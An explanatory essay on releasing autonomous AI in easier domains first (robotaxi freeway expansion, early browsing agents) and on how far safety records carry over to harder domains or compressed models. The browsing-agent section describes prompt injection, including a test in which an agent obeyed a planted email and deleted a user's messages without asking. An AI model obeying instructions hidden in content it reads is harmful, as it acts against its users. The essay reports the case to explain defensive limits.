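# Releasing AI autonomy in easier domains first and backporting it to weaker systems: does safety carry over?

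## Releasing autonomy in easy settings first, and carrying it back to weaker systems

Developers rarely release autonomous AI systems everywhere at once. A robotaxi company starts on a limited set of streets in good weather, and adds night, rain and faster roads later. A software company first lets an AI agent (a program in which a language model takes actions, such as editing files or filling in web forms) work where mistakes are easy to undo, and lets it make payments or send email after some experience with it. Once a capability works on the newest computer or the largest model, the developer often adapts it for older cars, cheaper vehicles or smaller models.

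After either step, the developer's record of safe operation comes from other roads or other hardware. How much of that record still counts as evidence, and what must the developer show again?

### Domains, platforms and supervision

A domain is the set of conditions or tasks in which a system may act. The vehicle industry uses a narrower term, operational design domain, for the operating conditions for which a driving system was specifically designed. The standard definition comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International. The conditions can include weather, geography, time of day, traffic and road features. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. For a software agent, the counterpart might be a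 list of permitted websites or of actions it may take without asking.

A domain tier is a group of domains that a developer opens to an AI system at the same time because they are about equally hard and a failure in any of them would do about the same harm. A robotaxi company's first tier might be dry city streets by day, its second might be the same streets at night and in rain, and its third might be freeways. The order of the tiers isn't always obvious, because difficulty and harm don't always rise together. A freeway has few pedestrians, for example, but crashes there happen at high speed.

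The platform is whatever the capability runs on. In a vehicle, it includes the computer, the sensors and the fallback equipment, such as a second braking circuit that still works when the first fails. In a software product, it is the particular model. Backporting a capability means bringing it from a stronger platform to an older, cheaper or smaller one. Programmers use the word for applying a fix from a new version of a program to an old one. Backporting an AI capability means transferring behaviour that a neural network learned, and the old computer often cannot hold that network.

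The human's role also changes. In supervised operation, which SAE International calls Level 2 when the system controls both steering and speed, a person must watch and be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 3, a person need not watch but must respond when the system asks. In driverless operation, Level 4, nobody in the vehicle has either duty while it stays within its domain. SAE illustrates the difference with a faulty brake caliper that pulls a car to the left in stop-and-go traffic. At Level 2, the driver notices and corrects the steering or switches the feature off, whereas a Level 4 system must itself detect the drift, correct it and keep driving in a limited mode until it can stop with as little risk as possible.

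A million supervised miles without a crash reflect the performance of the car and its driver together. Without a log of the driver's corrections, nobody can tell how the car would have done alone. Removing the driver therefore calls for new evidence, even if the roads and hardware stay the same.

### Why developers make these moves

Starting in an easy domain lets a developer learn where errors do little harm. A delivery robot that stops for no reason on a campus path is a nuisance, while a car that does the same on a freeway can kill someone. An early release also brings in revenue long before the system can handle every road. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, carried riders on city streets for years before it took them onto freeways.

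Driverless operation also produces data that a developer cannot easily get in other ways. In *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, Waymo argues that neither simulation nor test drivers can reproduce the range of situations a fully autonomous car meets. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, but it is reasonable, because a test driver who takes over cuts short the episode the developer hoped to learn from. These data come from the easy domain, though, and cover least well whatever the next domain will add.

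Regulators also set an order for releasing autonomy. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised new rules for autonomous vehicles in April 2026, which the law firm Covington summarises in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). A company must test with a driver in the vehicle, then without one, before it may open a commercial service. A light vehicle needs at least 100,000 test miles before driverless commercial service.

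The most obvious reason to move to another platform is cost. *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026) reports that Waymo's new van, the Ojai, opened to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles in August 2026. According to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026), the company wants a more cost-effective fleet, and about 300 of the vans now work alongside the older Jaguar cars in those cities. A cheaper platform is not necessarily worse, and the Ojai has a newer generation of Waymo's driving system. But it is a different platform, so the Jaguar's safety record does not cover it.

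Speed is another reason to use a smaller model. A car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers 29 metres every second, so a large model that needs a full second to choose an action is too slow to drive it. Some backports are also meant to keep a promise to customers. Tesla had sold cars with its Hardware 3 computer as having all the hardware that full self-driving would need. In June 2026, it began giving owners of those cars a reduced, still supervised version of its newer software, according to Electrek's *Tesla starts FSD v14 ‘Lite’ rollout to HW3 cars*.

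### Distillation, quantization and pruning

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and training sets the multipliers, called weights. A large network may have billions of them. An older or cheaper computer may lack the memory to hold them all or the speed to use them in time, so the developer has to make the network smaller.

Distillation trains a smaller network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Suppose that for one camera frame the teacher gives stopping a probability of 0.70, slowing down 0.25 and carrying on 0.05, while a half-trained student gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Training adjusts the student's weights to narrow the gap. A common measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum, over all the options, of the teacher's probability times the natural logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by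 the student's. In this example it is 0.12. If the student reaches 0.68, 0.26 and 0.06, it falls to about 0.001. The student learns more from the three probabilities than from the answer "stop" alone, because they also show that slowing down was a fair second choice and carrying on was not. But training reduces the average gap over all the examples, and a situation that occurs once in 10,000 frames barely affects the average. Waymo distils its large driving models into students that run in the car, and has separate onboard software check the students' trajectories.

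Quantization stores or computes a network's numbers with fewer bits. Developers often train in 16-bit or 32-bit floating point (FP16 or FP32), which allows very fine gradations. Eight bits allow 256 different values, and four bits only 16. If weights lie between −1 and 1 and the permitted values are evenly spaced, there can be 127 steps on each side of zero with eight bits and 7 with four. A weight of 0.337 then rounds to 43/127, or 0.339, in 8-bit integers (INT8), and to 2/7, or 0.286, in four bits, an error about 32 times as large. A weight of 0.05 becomes 0.047 in eight bits but zero in four. But 4-bit weights take up only about a quarter as much memory as 16-bit weights. Practical schemes choose a separate range for each small block of weights, which reduces the errors without removing them.

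In pruning, the developer deliberately removes weights, often the smallest, or whole units of the network. The rounding above had the same effect on the weight of 0.05. Suppose a unit multiplies three inputs by 0.80, −0.45 and 0.03 and adds the results. When every input is 1, dropping the last weight changes the output from 0.38 to 0.35, which may not matter. If a rare situation raises the third input to 20, the same cut changes the output from 0.95 to 0.35. Removing whole units shortens the calculation on any computer, but removing scattered weights saves time only where the hardware and software can skip the zeros.

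### Capability and safety properties

All three methods can change what a network does in a few cases while barely changing its average performance. Whether that is tolerable depends on which cases change. A safety property is a behaviour that testers can check and that must hold whatever else changes, such as stopping at a stop line or refusing to help with a crime.

A self-driving car's compressed network might keep it within 12 centimetres of the centre of its lane on average, as the original did, but stop at only 960 of every 1,000 stop lines instead of 999. Stop lines take up a small part of any drive, so the missed stops would barely change a score averaged over whole drives. A developer who looked only at that score would conclude that the backport had worked, even though it had preserved the capability and lost the safety property. An attentive driver would brake at most of the 40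 missed stops, but without one the car would roll into the intersection. Similarly, a compressed language model may answer ordinary questions as well as before but refuse fewer harmful requests.

### What a safety record covers

A safety claim always concerns a particular system in particular conditions. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) say the developer must show that a function is free from unreasonable risk in its intended context. The first global regulations for fully automated driving also require manufacturers to demonstrate that a system poses no unreasonable risk, as UN News reported in June in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley's account of the draft regulations, manufacturers do this through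 a safety case, a structured argument with evidence. It must show, among other things, that the manufacturer has validated the system for its intended scope.

The table takes a developer whose record comes from city streets, and assumes the same level of supervision throughout.

| | City streets by day | Freeways |
|---|---|---|
| **Original platform** | The existing record applies directly. | The developer knows the platform, but not how it copes with these conditions. |
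| **Weaker platform** | The developer knows the conditions, but not how this platform copes with them. | The developer has no direct record of the platform or of the conditions. |

The first kind of step moves right, to a harder domain on the same platform, while the backport moves down, to a weaker platform in the same domain. A developer who does both at once ends up in the bottom right-hand cell, where there is the least evidence.

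The weaker car may be unsafe on freeways even if the original car is safe there and the weaker car is safe in the city. Suppose the original car's camera detects a stopped vehicle at 150 metres and the weaker car's older camera detects it at 80. A car that reacts within half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 16 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour, and about 85 metres from 65. The weaker car would therefore need about five metres more than it has to stop on the freeway. The other three combinations of car and road leave ample stopping distance, so no number of safe miles in them would have revealed the problem.

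An old record still has some value, and *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) offers a way to calculate how much. The method is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from a degree of confidence and updates it as evidence comes in. It is also conservative, because it uses the least favourable starting assumption that fits what an assessor is prepared to state.

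In the worked example, an automated vehicle stays in the same city while winter gives way to summer. The assessor begins 80% confident, for each season, that the vehicle fails in no more than 1 in 10,000 scenarios. The assessor is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, since adverse scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. The assessor then evaluates the claim that the summer failure rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence in that claim is 84.4% if there is no winter record, and about 89.9% if the vehicle also completed 1,000 winter scenarios without failing. In this calculation, 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and each further winter scenario adds less than the one before.

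An exchange rate of roughly eight to one is poor, even though the example is favorable because the vehicle stays the same and the new domain is easier than the old. A developer moving into a harder domain cannot start out 90% confident that it is no worse, so the old record should count for less. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave to future work the case in which both the system and the domain change.

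California's rules deal more fully with new domains than with new platforms. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists seven changes that require new approval for a company that already runs a commercial service. Six concern the level of automation or the domain: a different level, a new type of road, a new area, a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher, different days or hours, and the removal of a restriction on conditions. For most light vehicles, approval requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 test miles throughout the intended domain. Only the seventh change, a new make or model of vehicle, concerns the platform. The list does not include a different computer or a smaller network in an already approved vehicle model.

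## Ranking the settings and choosing the first one

A safety record from one domain is weaker evidence about a harder one, so a developer needs to know which domains are harder before granting AI autonomy in any of them. The developer lists the candidate domains, rates each on the attributes that make failure likely or harmful, groups domains with similar ratings into tiers, and picks the first domain from the lowest tier. Rating the domains is difficult because a domain can be easy in one respect and dangerous in another.

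Five attributes cover most of what matters:

- How often hard situations arise. A car meets more jaywalkers and double-parked vans downtown than in a suburb.
- How bad a failure is. Clipping a kerb damages a wheel, while hitting a stopped truck at 65 miles per hour can kill.
- Whether the system can stop safely or undo what it did. A delivery robot can halt on the pavement, and a document editor can restore yesterday's version, but nobody can unsend an email that the recipient has read.
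- Whether anyone is trying to deceive the system. Few people set traps for cars, but attackers do write web pages to mislead AI agents.
- How soon someone notices an error. A passenger feels hard braking at once, whereas a wrong figure in a spreadsheet may stand for months.

These ratings depend on both the domain and the supervision. An attentive driver notices errors sooner and can bring the car to a safe stop, so the same road gets a lower rating at Level 2 than at Level 4. A developer who plans to remove the driver has to rate the road with no driver present.

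### Freeways and city streets

Freeways are easier than city streets on some of these attributes and harder on others. Lee (2025) points out in *Waymo is finally ready for freeway service* that a car on a freeway mostly has to stay in its lane and keep its distance, and seldom meets pedestrians, cyclists or complicated intersections. Many self-driving projects, including Tesla's, therefore began on freeways. By 2013, the Google project that became Waymo had a system that could drive on freeways while an employee watched.

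Yet Waymo did not offer the public driverless freeway rides until November 2025, about five years after opening its first driverless service. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said at the time that freeway driving is "very easy to learn, but very hard to master" at scale and without a human as backup, according to CleanTechnica's *Boom — Waymo Takes The Freeway*.

Speed is part of the reason, because a car travelling at 65 miles per hour has nearly seven times as much kinetic energy as the same car at 25. Mykel Kochenderfer, who directs the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory, also says in IBTimes UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways* that the consequences are more serious at freeway speeds, and adds that an early accident could delay the whole technology. Stopping is also harder on a freeway. On a city street, a robotaxi with a failing sensor can usually pull over, or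 stop in its lane while the cars behind still have time to react. On a freeway it may have to cross several lanes to reach the shoulder, and some stretches have no shoulder.

The scarcity of hard situations also slows learning. According to CleanTechnica, Pierre Kreitmann, a principal software engineer at Waymo, said that critical events happen less often on freeways, which gives the company fewer chances to see how its system handles them. Suppose that city streets produce ten hard situations per 1,000 miles and freeways produce one, and that a car mishandles one in 10,000 of them on both. If the average failure does 20 times as much harm on the freeway, the freeway is twice as dangerous per mile. Yet the developer needs a million freeway miles to see 1,000 hard situations, compared with 100,000 city miles.

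An attentive driver can deal with most of those rare situations, so freeways are a sensible place to start a supervised system. A driverless system has no driver to do this, which makes freeways a poor place to start it.

### The orders that vehicle developers chose

Waymo opened its first driverless service to the public in 2020 in the suburbs of Phoenix, where roads are wide and the weather is mostly dry. It then expanded to San Francisco's denser streets. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the company began serving Los Angeles in November 2024, and that its cars there started driving on freeways in January 2025 with only employees as riders. Employees in Phoenix could take freeway trips a year earlier, according to Waymo's *From surface streets to freeways, safely expanding our rider-only testing* (2024).

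Waymo then opened freeway rides to the public in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025 (*Taking riders further, safely with freeways*, 2025). Driving in snow comes later still, with a new generation of sensors that Waymo presented in February 2026 and that should let it expand into places with extreme winter weather.

Waymo thus expanded onto freeways in stages, by rider as well as by road. Carrying employees first keeps the number of trips small and gives the company detailed reports on each ride. It doesn't protect people in other cars, who face the same risk whoever the passenger is.

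European regulators instead began on the motorway, but only at low speeds. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself until it asks the driver to take over. It came into force on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. The original rules allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometres per hour, and only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW, in *ALKS*, describes the first version as primarily a traffic jam assistant.

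The amended text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), raised the limit to 130 kilometres per hour from January 2023. A car may exceed 60 only if it can change lanes by itself during an emergency stop, which it makes when the driver has not responded or something serious has failed. This condition makes sense because stopping in a lane where traffic is moving at 130 is likely to cause a crash, whereas in a jam it is a nuisance.

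Another clause shows how closely a safety requirement can depend on its domain. Up to 60 kilometres per hour, the system must avoid hitting a pedestrian who walks across in plain view. Above that speed, it need only have strategies to reduce the potential for a collision. Regulators can accept the weaker requirement because pedestrians are not supposed to be on these roads. Meeting it does not show that a car would be safe on a 70-kilometre-per-hour road with a pedestrian crossing. The same UN forum has since moved beyond lane keeping to regulations for fully automated driving, which UN News reported in June 2026.

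Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, had to include highways from the start because its customers want freight moved between cities, so it simplified other conditions. Its driverless service began between Dallas and Houston in April 2025 with one truck making two runs a day in daylight, according to Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Begins Nighttime Driverless Truck Runs Between Dallas and Houston*. Night runs started in July, with three trucks. A route to El Paso followed, and in February 2026 the company announced that its trucks could drive in rain, fog and heavy wind (Aurora, 2026). More severe rain and complex construction zones are next, according to Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026).

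Human accident statistics are an unreliable guide to which domains are hard for a machine. Aurora (2025) notes that 37% of fatal crashes involving large trucks happen at night, and attributes this to poor visibility and tired drivers. But a computer doesn't tire, and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, supplies its own light. Aurora says its lidar detects objects more than 450 metres away in the dark. Rain and fog do interfere with the pulses, so it can make sense to allow driving at night before driving in rain.

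Tesla, by contrast, offers its system on nearly all roads but requires the driver to supervise, and it hopes to remove the human later. Lee reported that, as of November 2025, every Tesla in commercial service had a human safety operator on board. This approach exposes the software to every kind of road from the start, so Tesla learns early about situations that Waymo postponed for years. However, safety on the hardest roads depends on the driver's attention. As the software improves, the remaining errors are the unusual ones, and drivers may watch less closely because they have less to correct.

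### Limits on the first browsing agents

The companies that released AI agents for web browsers in 2025 restricted which sites the agents could visit, what actions they could take and who could use them, since the web had no equivalent of daylight or dry roads. The companies worried most about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email, hoping the agent will obey them.

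OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* describes the limits on an agent the company released in January 2025. Operator would decline banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, such as whom to hire. It was supposed to ask for approval before placing an order or sending an email, and the user had to type in passwords and payment details. For a later version, OpenAI also required users to watch the agent work on certain high-risk sites, including email.

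In October 2025, OpenAI put an agent into its own browser, Atlas. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) says the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or reach other programs on the computer. On financial sites, it paused to make sure the user was watching. Users could also run it logged out, so it had no access to their accounts. According to the help page that Willison quotes, the agent also could not use saved passwords.

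Anthropic also limited who could use its agent for the Chrome browser. The pilot began in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers, and in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* Anthropic asked for testers whose setups were not safety-critical or sensitive. The company blocked the agent from financial services, adult content and pirated content, and the agent asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Anthropic took these precautions because some attacks succeeded in testing even after it added new defences. Across 123 test cases covering 29 kinds of attack, 23.6% of attacks succeeded without the new defences and 11.2% succeeded with them.

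One of those attacks also shows that a list of permitted sites is a weaker boundary than a map of permitted streets. The testers sent an email claiming that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted them without asking. The email site was harmless, but anyone can put text into an inbox, so permission to use that one site had exposed the agent to strangers. Anthropic's new defences stopped this attack.

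Both companies have since relaxed their limits. Anthropic opened its agent to every paid plan in 2026 (*Claude in Chrome is generally available*). The agent can now also approve its own actions, after a classifier (a separate model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) has compared each one with the user's request. In a newer and harder set of attacks, 3.8% of those that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded without extra safeguards, and none did with them. Against another model, Claude Fable 5, 0.3% still succeeded with the safeguards on. This is a large improvement on the pilot's 11.2%, although the figures are not directly comparable because both the attacks and the models have changed.

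The rules for sites have changed less evenly. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the agent may now visit financial sites if the user gives permission, while adult and pirated content remain blocked. A mistake on a bank's website can do far more harm than one on a pirate film site, so harm alone cannot explain why financial sites were opened first. Customers presumably have more use for an agent that can read a bank statement. Anthropic still forbids the agent to trade shares and advises against using it to manage financial accounts. Its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* also rules out purchases, new accounts and permanent deletions, regardless of what the user has approved.

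OpenAI has retired Atlas, and its replacement can do more. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the agent in the desktop app can start downloads and work across several tabs, and it asks before using a new website unless the user has chosen a looser setting. A separate browser that runs on OpenAI's servers can work on sites where the user has signed in. According to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*, this browser asks before using a site by default and requires further confirmation for consequential actions.

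For agents that write and run code, network access is a natural way to separate safer settings from riskier ones. If a program goes wrong on an isolated machine, the developer can delete the machine and start again. A program with internet access can send out private data or fetch hostile instructions, and deleting the machine won't undo either. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent that could execute code from its launch in July 2025, but with only limited network access.

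### A scored example

Suppose a company is choosing which of four tasks a browsing agent should be the first to do without approval. It scores each task's attributes from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst, and adds up the scores. It then repeats the sum with irreversibility counted three times, because it thinks a mistake it cannot undo matters most.

| Domain | Hard situations | Severity | Irreversibility | Deception | Slow to notice | Equal weights | Irreversibility tripled |
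|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending appointment reminders to customers | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 11 | 21 |
| Editing shared documents | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 14 |
| Reordering supplies from an approved shop | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 13 | 19 |
| Researching products on public websites, logged out | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 14 | 16 |

With equal weights, the reminders rank first because they follow a template and the agent reads only the company's own calendar. Tripling the weight on irreversibility moves them to last place, because the agent cannot take back a reminder sent to 500 customers with the wrong date. The same change moves research from last place to second. Many web pages are misleading, but an agent that isn't logged in to anything can do little harm beyond recommending a bad printer.

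Document editing comes first at any weight above 1.25, and the order of all four settings stays the same above 2, so the company doesn't need to settle on a weight of exactly three. It would have little reason to trust the order if small changes in the weight kept reversing it. The tripled scores suggest two tiers, with documents and research in the first and supplies and reminders in the second.

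A weakness of adding scores is that good marks can cancel out a terrible one. Expected harm, by contrast, is the chance of a failure multiplied by the damage it would do. A cautious developer can therefore add a veto that keeps any domain with a 5 for severity or irreversibility out of the first tier, whatever its total. That rule would have excluded the reminders even with equal weights.

The company could also change the task so that the agent only drafts the reminders and an employee sends them. Irreversibility would then fall from 5 to 1 and the tripled total from 21 to 9, the lowest of all. But the employee would be supervising the agent, so even a year of correct reminders would not show that the agent can send them alone.

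### Whether easy domains hide later failures

A developer who starts in an easy setting may build up a long, clean record that contains almost none of the situations that will cause trouble later. Aurora says bad weather constrained its driverless trucks in Texas about 40% of the time in their first year, and a truck that stays parked in a storm collects no evidence about driverless operation in storms. Similarly, a browsing agent that keeps to trusted sites meets fewer attacks than it would on the open web.

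The objection is right about the record, but a developer can look for evidence elsewhere. Before removing the human from its freeway cars, Waymo had driven millions of autonomous freeway miles in cars and trucks with a specialist on board. It also used closed courses and simulation to prepare for rare events such as motorcyclists riding between lanes and vehicle malfunctions at speed, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides in the US* (2025). Aurora ran more than four million tests before it cleared its software for rain. Anthropic's testers wrote attacks themselves instead of waiting for real ones. This evidence helps, but staged tests include only the events that somebody thought of. Anthropic gave that as a reason for running a pilot, since its staff could not reproduce the requests, websites and malicious content that real use would involve.

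The objection also affects which domain should come first. The scores above count frequent hard situations as a drawback because they make a domain less safe, but they also make it better for learning, provided that each failure does little harm, is soon noticed and is easy to undo. Slow city streets meet these conditions better than freeways do. Among the four browsing tasks, the company would see far more attempts at deception in research on public websites than in document editing, at little risk. A company that worries mainly about prompt injection might therefore give the agent autonomy in research first, despite its slightly worse score, and have someone review the pages that misled the agent.

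## Deciding when to open the next setting

Once a system has worked well in its first domain, the developer must decide how much that record counts in the next one and how much new evidence to collect. If the old record didn't count at all, a self-driving car developer would need more new driving than most companies do in a decade to assess rare harms such as deaths.

### How many failure-free miles are enough

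Suppose a car has the same small chance p of failing in every mile, regardless of what happened in earlier miles. The probability that it completes n miles without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out values of p that would make this probability less than 5%, so the largest remaining value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so this largest value is about 3/n.

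If a self-driving car has driven n miles without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/n per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because a car with a higher rate would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such trials. The rule works for any repeated task, so a browsing agent that has placed 3,000 orders without a wrong one has an upper bound of one wrong order in 1,000. But the rule assumes that the failure rate stays the same, and an attacker who finds a new trick can suddenly raise an agent's rate.

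Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation. In 2013, crashes on American roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles (2.996 / 0.0000000109) without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only an upper limit on it, would take 8.8 billion miles.

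Waymo had driven about 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026, as Sataua reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). That is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million, but it combines every kind of road. If 5% of those miles, or 13.5 million, were on freeways and nobody died on them, the upper bound on the freeway death rate would be 3 divided by 13.5 million, or about 22 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 20 times the human average. That record would be consistent with a car much safer than a human driver or one many times more dangerous. At a million freeway miles a week, Waymo would need more than five years to reach 275 million.

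Developers can't wait that long before opening a domain, so they also count events that happen more often. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in which human drivers had 4.06 crashes per million miles. About 740,000 miles without a crash would rule out a higher rate than that. Hard braking and near misses are even more common, but to use them the developer must assume how many near misses occur for each death. A ratio taken from human driving may not hold for a computer, because a car that fails to detect a hazard does not brake hard for it.

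### What the old record can add

The winter and summer calculation by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues changed only the conditions, not the vehicle. A developer that opens a new domain usually changes the software too, and hopes the new version is better. In *On reliability assessment when a software-based system is replaced...*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) proved that using the old version's record as a seemingly cautious starting point for the new one can make an assessor overconfident, even if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse.

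Suppose an assessor wants no more than one serious failure per million miles. The old software has an 80% chance of being good, with 0.1 failures per million miles, and a 20% chance of being bad, with 10. In the new version, the developer has reduced the bad figure from 10 to 2 and changed nothing else, so it is certainly no worse. The new version then drives a million miles without a failure. If the assessor reuses the old figures, confidence that the software is good comes out above 99.99%, because software that fails 10 times per million miles would hardly ever get that far. With the correct figures, it is 96.4%. The milder fault is harder to find, since software that fails twice per million miles has a 14% chance of driving that far without a failure.

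In *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) found that the usual practice of starting a service small and expanding it after each period without failures is largely sound under the right conditions. They also worked out how much confidence this practice justifies. As a simplified example, suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car has no dangerous flaw. For the other 10%, the assessor assumes that a flaw causes failures at whatever rate makes the next stage riskiest. Before the car has driven, the chance of a failure could be as high as 10%. After a failure-free stage of any length, the chance of a failure is at most 2.6% over the same distance again and at most 7.3% over ten times that distance.

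The risk falls because a flaw that often causes failures would probably have appeared already, and a flaw that rarely does will probably not appear in the next stage if that stage is short. A developer can therefore limit the risk by making each stage no longer than the record so far.

This works only if the new miles are like the old ones and the system has not changed. Putting more cars on the same freeways can meet both conditions. City miles are not enough like freeway miles, so when cars with a city record move onto freeways, the first stage has to be short or build on supervised freeway miles.

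Some of the city evidence should still carry over. The onboard computer probably crashes about as often per hour on a freeway as in a city. The car's ability to recognise a motorcycle may also carry over, provided that the developer checks it at freeway distances and speeds. Before removing the driver, the developer can also measure how often difficult situations arise on freeways, because a supervised car can count them as well as a driverless one. It then needs new evidence mainly about how the car handles situations that occur only on freeways or are more dangerous there.

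In *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with a California regulator, Waymo calls its technology "highly transferable to new environments", though it also promises to validate it in each new area before removing the driver. The IIHS study gives some reason for caution. Overall, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than human drivers. But the advantage was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026). Relative to local human drivers, the cars therefore crashed about 2.7 times as often in San Francisco as in Phoenix. They still did better than humans in all three cities, but a prediction based on the Phoenix figure would have greatly overstated their advantage in San Francisco.

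### Waymo's readiness criteria

In *Safe to Deploy*, published in June 2025, Waymo says it applies twelve acceptance criteria before it releases a safety-relevant software update, moves into a new area or introduces a new vehicle. The criteria are meant to establish that the system meets its stated requirements, performs well for the particular use and location, and has known risks under control. Waymo must also have monitoring in place to catch new risks. The company combines measurements with expert judgement because it thinks no single metric is enough.

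A steering committee and a safety board then decide whether the remaining risk is within targets the company set beforehand. After release, Waymo compares the crash data with its predictions.

Setting the targets first is sensible, because a company that has already seen its results can always find a target they meet. It is also right to apply the same criteria to new places and new vehicles, because the old record is weaker evidence of safety in either case. But the summary gives no figures for the targets, so an outsider cannot tell how much freeway evidence Waymo required. It also covers only the decision to go ahead, not when Waymo would withdraw from a domain it had opened.

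### What California requires

California is the only state that requires a set number of test miles for its permits, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Under the April 2026 rules, most light vehicles need 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before they can enter driverless commercial service. Heavy trucks need 500,000 at each stage. Enlarging the operating domain later requires 25,000 miles, or 250,000 for a heavy truck.

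These distances are far too short to establish safety by themselves. By the rule of three, a car that has driven 25,000 miles without a crash could still crash up to 120 times per million miles, about 30 times the human rate in the IIHS study. The miles must cover the whole intended domain, but the California DMV doesn't set a share for each type of road. If a company drives 5% of its 25,000 miles, or 1,250 miles, on freeways, and a car meets a lane closure on average once every 5,000 freeway miles, there is a 78% chance that the company's testing includes no lane closures.

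The mileage rule can screen out a system that is plainly unready, but the decision depends mainly on the updated safety case, which the company may support with simulation as well as road tests. The company must also name any common conditions in which its cars cannot drive reliably. The California DMV gives construction zones as one example, so a developer that is unsure about them could exclude them when it opens freeways.

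Waymo received its approvals before these rules took effect. On 21 November 2025, the DMV approved a larger domain for the company's driverless service. Until then, Waymo had been limited to the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and, for the most part, the city of Los Angeles, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The same approval covered both new territory, including San Diego and Sacramento, and a new vehicle, the Ojai van.

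Waymo already had permission to drive on freeways before this approval. According to Waymo, only the map of its domain had changed since the DMV's previous approval in March 2025. The domain covered all road types and speed limits, day and night, in any rain or fog, and excluded only widespread snow or ice. Waymo could therefore have offered freeway rides months earlier than it did, and it chose to offer them to employees before the public. A permit this broad leaves nearly all decisions about tiers to the developer.

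Waymo also needed approval from a second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), before it could carry paying passengers in the new areas. It applied on 28 January 2026 and received approval on 14 August, according to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled robotaxis could block buses and trolleys, citing a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025. The commission's staff asked Waymo how it would protect riders during such disruptions, but they reviewed only its passenger safety plan and held that the DMV alone decides whether the cars can drive safely on public roads.

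### Waymo's year on the freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, at first only on selected trips, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Will Finally Let Its Cars Take The Freeway*. The cars could drive up to the posted limit, which was 65 miles per hour in some areas, and the company worked out procedures with the highway police in California and Arizona. Some trips were still long, such as the 45-mile ride down U.S. 101 from San Francisco to San Jose's airport, Police1 reported. Waymo later added freeway rides in Miami and Austin.

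In May 2026, Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide after its cars drove into construction zones. In June, it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen cases in which its cars entered closed freeway work zones (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The company made changes and gradually resumed the rides starting in late July.

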